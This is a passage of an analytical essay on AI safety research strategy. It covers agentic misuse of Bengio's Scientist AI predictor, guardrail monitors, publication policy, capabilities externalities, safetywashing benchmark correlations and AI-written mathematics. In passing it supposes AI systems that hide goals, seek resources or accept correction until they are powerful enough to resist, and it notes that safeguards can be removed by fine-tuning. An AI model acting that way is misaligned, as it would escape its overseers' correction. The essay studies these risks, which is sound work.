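The obvious objection to Scientist AI is that a few lines of code could make it an agent. A program could list actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve a goal, and carry out the one most likely to succeed. AIXI has this structure, with a planner added to Solomonoff's predictor. According to Richens and colleagues, an accurate world model is enough to work out a good policy for any well-defined objective without further experience.

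Planning takes some work because, as with AIXI, there are soon too many possible futures to check one by one. But if the predictor understands agents, a user could skip this search by asking it what a brilliant hacker would do next and then doing that. Removing this understanding would defeat one of the system's main purposes, because a guardrail needs it to recognise dangerous agents.

Developers already build predictors for use in agents. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes three main approaches to building generalist agents, one of which is to learn a predictive model that supports planning and control.

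Bengio and colleagues accept that people could use their predictor as part of an agent. Their guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse. Where a system needs agency, they want to put it in separate code that people can inspect, with the predictor checking each action. This design has an advantage over a language model whose goals, if it has any, are somewhere in its parameters, but it doesn't help if someone copies the predictor and removes the checks. According to Infobae, Bengio has said that even a safe method needs strong governance because the wrong people could misuse it.

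His plan also makes the problem larger. According to TRT World, he told the Guardian that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hopes governments or AI companies will pay to train one at the scale of the leading models. A better guardrail would also be more useful to someone who wanted an agent. A company could keep the predictor's parameters secret and limit the questions people may ask, but the predictor's safety would then depend partly on the company, not only on its lack of goals.

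### Choosing what to investigate

Another objection is that science requires agency. Scientists choose which questions to ask and which experiments to run, and they make these choices to learn something.

Bengio and colleagues reply that designing good experiments doesn't require human-like agency, because people can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs. One standard way is to calculate how much information each experiment is expected to give about which theory is right. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict that an experiment will succeed 70 per cent of the time, its result can't help us choose between them. If one theory gives a second experiment a 90 per cent chance of success and the other gives it 10 per cent, either result will leave us 90 per cent confident in one of the theories. The second experiment gives 0.53 bits of information on average,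 and the first gives none. A program can rank experiments this way without having goals, and a person can decide whether to run them.

The reply works well for one experiment at a time. Over a long research programme, however, the most informative plan might start with acquiring more laboratories and computers, as it would for an agent with almost any other goal. A system that chose and carried out such a plan would be an agent whose goal was knowledge. The 2026 design is meant to prevent this by training each predictor only on data people have already collected. New observations can enter a later training run, but the current run doesn't reward the predictor for influencing them. If separate code chooses the experiments, its criteria must be explicit. But Bengio and colleagues don't try to show that agents built this way are safe, so their argument doesn't yet cover an automated research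 programme.

For hard questions, a component of the predictor called the Explainer chooses which intermediate statements to propose, such as the steps of a proof, and the predictor estimates whether each is true. Much of the work in mathematics is deciding which steps are worth considering. A system that became very good at this might develop something like a goal of its own, even if its training rewarded only good explanations of fixed data. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a goal would either appear in the written explanations, where people could find it, or require a coordinated pattern of errors, which they think is rare. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words.

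This concern is more serious if Byrnes is right that general intelligence probably depends on curiosity. Developers might then have to make the Explainer curious about ideas without making it want to change the world to satisfy that curiosity.

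## Objections to judging research by its field

Bengio needs a theory of agency to build systems without agency, and his predictors would be useful as guardrails only if they were also very capable. Cases like this make some researchers doubt that anyone should judge research by its field. Some of these researchers want people to publish more than that rule suggests, while others want people to publish almost nothing.

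### Judging each result separately

Most research on AI could help with both alignment and capabilities. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examine 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction. They included directions with possible harmful side effects because leaving them out would have produced "a very empty document". If nearly everything is dual-use, a result's field may be a poor guide to its safety. The risk depends on what the particular result makes possible and who hears about it. For example, a theorem might do some harm if presented in a talk at an AI company but none if published in a philosophy journal.

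Researchers have to choose a field years before they have a result, and even once the result exists, its field helps predict whether it is harmful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 100 results about agency would be harmful because it would noticeably speed up AI, compared with ten in 100 about learning, and that a reviewer flags 80 per cent of the harmful results but also 20 per cent of the harmless ones. A flagged result about learning then has a 31 per cent chance of being harmful, and a flagged result about agency only 3.9 per cent, so a sensible reviewer would take the field into account.

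But the review matters too, because a result about learning that passes it has a 2.7 per cent chance of being harmful, lower than the chance for the flagged result about agency. So the rule could be a reasonable starting estimate, as long as people are willing to revise it when they look at the result.

### Publishing almost nothing

Other researchers accept differential progress but think that almost no AI research passes the test. They argue that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building any superintelligence at all, and that far more people and money are devoted to the second problem. They add that a design for an aligned system is usually only a few changes away from a design for an unaligned one. They conclude that publishing an insight about AI mostly helps people build unaligned systems. They reject the defence that an idea is already public, because discussing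 it draws more attention to it, and the defence that one paper makes little difference, because a small harm is still a harm. On this view, researchers should share ideas about AI only with trusted colleagues, and the rule is much too permissive about agency.

This is stricter than MIRI's 2018 policy, which allowed researchers to release results that had a specific benefit. Its supporters admit that alignment researchers have no good system for sharing work privately and would find alignment harder to solve without publishing. They accept these drawbacks partly because they think alignment takes more sequential work than capabilities do.

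However, that premise is also a reason to publish. If each step in alignment has to wait for the one before, a researcher who can't read about the previous step must repeat it or work on something else. In terms of Soares's margin, secrecy may delay AGI, but it may also delay the alignment work that has to finish first.

It is also hard to advance a field by accident. One defender of interpretability research points out that useful ideas for capabilities have mostly come from people who were looking for them. For example, transformers came from thinking about how to do as much computation as possible in parallel. When hundreds of very able people are trying to improve AI directly, someone who isn't trying will rarely get there first. This seems right about most papers, but it is less reassuring about the rare insights that nobody else is looking for, which worried Soares most.

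### When alignment might need better reasoning

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, makes almost the opposite argument. He thinks safety researchers might need to work on certain capabilities and perhaps publish the results.

"Slop" here means AI output that looks right but isn't. When Demski wrote the piece in early 2025, the models he asked for proofs often assumed what they were meant to prove. He worries that a company will ask an early, powerful AI how to align its successor, receive a convincing but wrong answer, and act on it. He therefore wants AI systems to reason more coherently, which includes using what they know wherever it is relevant, putting valid reasoning ahead of reaching a desired conclusion, and recognising the limits of their knowledge.

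Demski thinks ideas from logical induction might help, because it has formal guarantees about its reasoning. He adds that people he knows have long seen a risk that mainstream developers would take capability insights from it. This is awkward for the rule because logical induction has so far been one of its best examples of harmless theory, yet a specialist in agent foundations is proposing to use it to make AI reason better.

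The best reply came from a commenter who thought an AI that produces less slop is simply a more capable AI. Suppose an AI good enough to help with alignment would arrive in three years and superintelligence in five. If Demski's research brings both forward by a year, people still have two years to work with the helpful AI, but one year less to prepare before it arrives. They might as well have waited for someone else to make the improvement.

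The research would be worthwhile if it brought the helpful AI forward by more than it brought superintelligence forward. If the helpful AI arrived nine months earlier and superintelligence only three, people would gain six months to work with that AI before superintelligence arrived. Another commenter suggested this three-to-one ratio. The critic thought the ratio was one to one, because the main thing still missing from a dangerous superintelligence is the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly, which Demski wants to improve.

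Demski thinks the comparison of speeds leaves something out. An AI may do very well on whatever people can easily test and then fail suddenly on something slightly different, so that people trust it too much. If its abilities declined more gradually, they would notice its limits sooner. He compares the choice to giving a reckless teenager shoes that make him run faster but also improve his reactions and judgement. This is a real benefit, but it depends on companies slowing down when their own AI tells them that it doesn't know how to proceed safely, and the critic doubted that they would.

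### When success brings deployment forward

Even research that doesn't improve capabilities might speed up the use of AI if it succeeds. Michael Nielsen, who thinks the main danger is the power AI gives people rather than a loss of control, regards alignment as a kind of safety that the market already supplies. Customers want systems that follow instructions, so companies pay for alignment work, and each success makes powerful AI easier to sell. The market does much less to stop dangerous technologies from spreading. Safeguards are also easy to remove. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model much more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic agent.

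If Nielsen is right, a theory of agency might make the world more dangerous by leading companies to deploy powerful systems sooner, even if the rule's first claim is true and the theory helps alignment far more than it helps capabilities.

Some readers replied that losing control is dangerous enough by itself. AI systems that ran ordinary robots and infrastructure could cut people off from food and power without inventing anything. An aligned superintelligence might also refuse to develop technologies that human institutions can't manage, but somebody else could still build a superintelligence that would develop them.

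Better alignment will bring a product's release forward if the company is delaying it because it is unreliable. If the company would have released it anyway, better alignment only makes the product safer. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who work on AI safety, accept that safer systems are easier to sell, but think the effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They add that anyone who refused to risk any acceleration would have to stop discussing the dangers of AI, since the discussion might attract investors.

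### Motivated reasoning

People who estimate whether their own research is good on balance usually want the answer to be yes. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes how capabilities research can pass for safety research. Readers assume that whatever a famous safety team publishes is about safety, companies want to look responsible, and grant applicants describe their work in terms funders like.

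Verbal arguments are a weak defence against this, because both sides can usually find a good one. Ren and colleagues give the example of adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail. One could argue that it has little to do with capability, since people can be intelligent and still vulnerable to poison. But one could also argue that a robust model must have learned to generalize better, and that generalizing is a large part of intelligence.

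This objection is stronger against judging each result separately than against the rule, since a fixed rule leaves less room for special pleading. But researchers can still choose how to label their work. Someone who improved regret minimisation could call the result game theory when talking to a safety funder and learning theory when talking to a company.

Researchers can't avoid the problem by refusing to make estimates, because they still have to decide what to work on. They could ask people with no stake in the project to make the estimates, or try to measure the effects.

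### Writing down the side effects

Critch and Krueger briefly discuss how each of their 29 research directions might do harm. They were partly responding to a 2018 proposal by a group of computer scientists, who wanted reviewers to insist that papers consider bad effects as well as good ones. The group compared its field to a medical profession that wrote about the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects.

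The 29 directions include subjects from both sides of the rule, such as learning people's preferences and finding reliable ways to shut a system down. A written account of side effects is more useful than the name of a field because it describes how the harm would happen, so others can check whether the account is plausible and look for ways to prevent the harm.

A discussion of side effects doesn't settle whether to go ahead with the research. Critch and Krueger describe the side effects as possibilities, not forecasts, and call their method "highly rudimentary". The discussions don't estimate size or probability, so nobody can use them to compare two research directions. An author who wants to continue can also list only mild side effects.

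### Research without capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Woodside want safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, which are gains in general capabilities that come as a side effect of their work, and to show by measurement that they have done so.

Hendrycks and Woodside give the example of anomaly detection, the task of noticing when an image is unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could report progress on safety after merely building a better classifier. But when Hendrycks and Woodside extended the trend to a classifier that makes no mistakes, they found that it would still give an unfamiliar image a higher anomaly score than a familiar one only about 88 per cent of the time. Doing better requires methods that improve detection at a given level of accuracy, which are the methods they want.

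"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" divides some broad goals into parts and classifies each part as capability or safety. Truthfulness, for example, includes having correct beliefs, expressing the right amount of confidence in them, and reporting them honestly. The paper counts the first as a capability and the other two as safety. It also cautions against training AI on people's preferences about how to do tasks, because people prefer smarter assistants and such training could therefore increase capabilities.

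This criterion doesn't follow the division between agency and learning. Its list of general capabilities includes optimization and learning from unlabelled data, but also planning, making decisions in sequence and open-ended goals. A better theory of planning would therefore be suspect even though it concerns agency, and a learning method that made a trained classifier better at noticing anomalies could be fine.

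The criterion may be too strict if Demski is right that alignment needs some new capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside accept that alignment could one day need them, but they think researchers can already work on more than a dozen safety problems without them. They are also sceptical of research that starts from a hypothetical superintelligence, because it gives researchers few chances to find out whether they are making progress.

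### Correlating safety with capability

Ren and colleagues, who include Hendrycks, turned part of this idea into a statistical test. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on the same scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This single number, the capability score, accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores.

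Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if there is no relationship and −1 if the order is reversed. If four models are in the same order on both lists except that the middle two are swapped, it is 0.8. They treat anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another.

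| What a high safety score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| The model recognises everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| It avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| It gives the kind of answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Its confidence matches its accuracy (RMS calibration error) | 0.20 |
| It resists jailbreaks, prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
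| It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| It lacks knowledge that would help someone make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A company could improve its score on these just by training a larger model, and then call the improvement progress on safety.

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of subject. Suppose one model is 50 per cent confident in every answer and is right half the time, while another is 90 per cent confident and is right 90 per cent of the time. Both have a calibration error of 0. But the Brier score, where lower is better, also depends on accuracy, so the first model gets 0.25 and the second 0.09. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for the calibration error.

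Later work suggests that safety scores are even harder to interpret. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. One widely used bias test agreed better with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds signs of three separate abilities in the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One of these, how strictly a model refuses requests, was almost unrelated to another that included avoiding misconceptions, so a single safety score would hide differences between them.

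The correlations can also be unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether models can distinguish safe from unsafe records of an AI agent's actions. The share of safe records that a model correctly labelled had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across their first nine models, but only 0.16 once they had 20. They also found that a program that labelled every record unsafe would get a better headline score than five of the 21 models, all of which could distinguish the records to some extent. Ren and colleagues had 26 models, so their very high correlations are probably real, but some of the moderate ones might change with a different selection of models.

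A more basic limitation is that Ren and colleagues measured whether more capable models get better safety scores, whereas a capabilities externality is the reverse effect, in which safety work makes a model more capable. A safety score might rise with capability even if some method could raise it without changing capability. Measuring the externality requires applying a safety method to a model and comparing its safety and capability scores before and after.

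Even this comparison leaves out the people who use the model. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the same knowledge can make a model a good chemistry tutor and help someone do harm, so safety depends partly on who uses the model and for what.

### Why nobody can score a theorem

The correlation test compares models, so to measure a theorem's effect, somebody first has to turn the theorem into a change in how a model works. Researchers could do this for maximal update parametrization, but nobody yet knows how to do it for functional decision theory.

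Measuring a theorem's effect might become possible later, but by then the theorem will have long been public. A test of the Bradley-Terry model in 1952 would have found no effect on AI, yet seventy years later the model was helping to train ChatGPT. A test that counts only present effects will therefore make a theory look harmless whenever its uses are slow to arrive. Such a test would especially understate the risk of the theory of agency, since much of it is still far from use in any working system.

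Ren and colleagues conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research on machine learning, and that measurement should replace it. They have a good case when theorists make claims about models that already exist. But a mathematician deciding whether to publish a theorem has nothing to measure yet, and must rely on the arguments that Ren and colleagues distrust.

### When AI systems prove the theorems

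All of this assumes that new mathematics is scarce, but it may be becoming less so. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased AI model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

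It isn't yet clear how many of the results are right. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a wrong sign and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also corrected 14 others.

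Press reports mention fields such as algebra, geometry, logic and theoretical computer science, but not decision theory or the theory of neural networks. Still, a model that can work in those fields could presumably work on the other two as well.

Proofs will become easier to produce first for problems that are already stated precisely. Learning theory has many of these, such as how quickly a given algorithm reaches a given error, and so does Kosoy's agenda. In much of the rest of agent foundations, people are still trying to work out what to prove, so a machine that answers questions is less help there.

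Agent foundations has very few mathematicians, so it might gain proportionally more from proofs that take little effort to produce, as Millidge hopes. AI may also learn to find the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspected OpenAI's model had posed some of the problems itself, because they were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't respond to a question about this.

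Proofs that are easy to produce might also shorten the serial work that worries Soares, but only if people don't have to understand each step before taking the next. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. If alignment depends on people acquiring better concepts, as Soares thinks, a correct proof that nobody understands doesn't help them much.

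Learning theory looks easier to apply than agency theory. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that a new optimizer trains networks faster. A developer can test the optimizer with a few small training runs, without checking the proof. Now suppose the AI claims to have proved that a certain design will never resist correction. Testing can't establish this, since the system might accept correction until it is powerful enough to resist, so people have to rely on the proof. If the proof depends on ten earlier results, each with an independent 95 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 60 per cent.

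A proof in Lean would remove most of that doubt, but it wouldn't show that the formal definition of "resisting correction" covers what people are worried about, or that the real system satisfies the theorem's assumptions. A proof checker can't solve this form of Demski's problem with slop. He had suggested asking AI for machine-checkable proofs to catch bad ones, and OpenAI's model now produces many machine-checkable proofs. There is no public evidence that logical induction contributed to this, which supports the critic who advised him to wait.

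If such models become common, the difference between the two theories may matter less when people decide what to publish. Agency theory has been fairly safe partly because few people who build AI read it. A company could soon have a model search all of it for anything useful, much as researchers turned theorems about regret into poker programs, but in far less time. Keeping a result secret would also achieve less, because a company with such a model could rediscover it once somebody thought to ask the question, so revealing the question might be more sensitive than revealing the answer. For now, the company with the model has an advantage because it decides which problems to work on and sees the results first.
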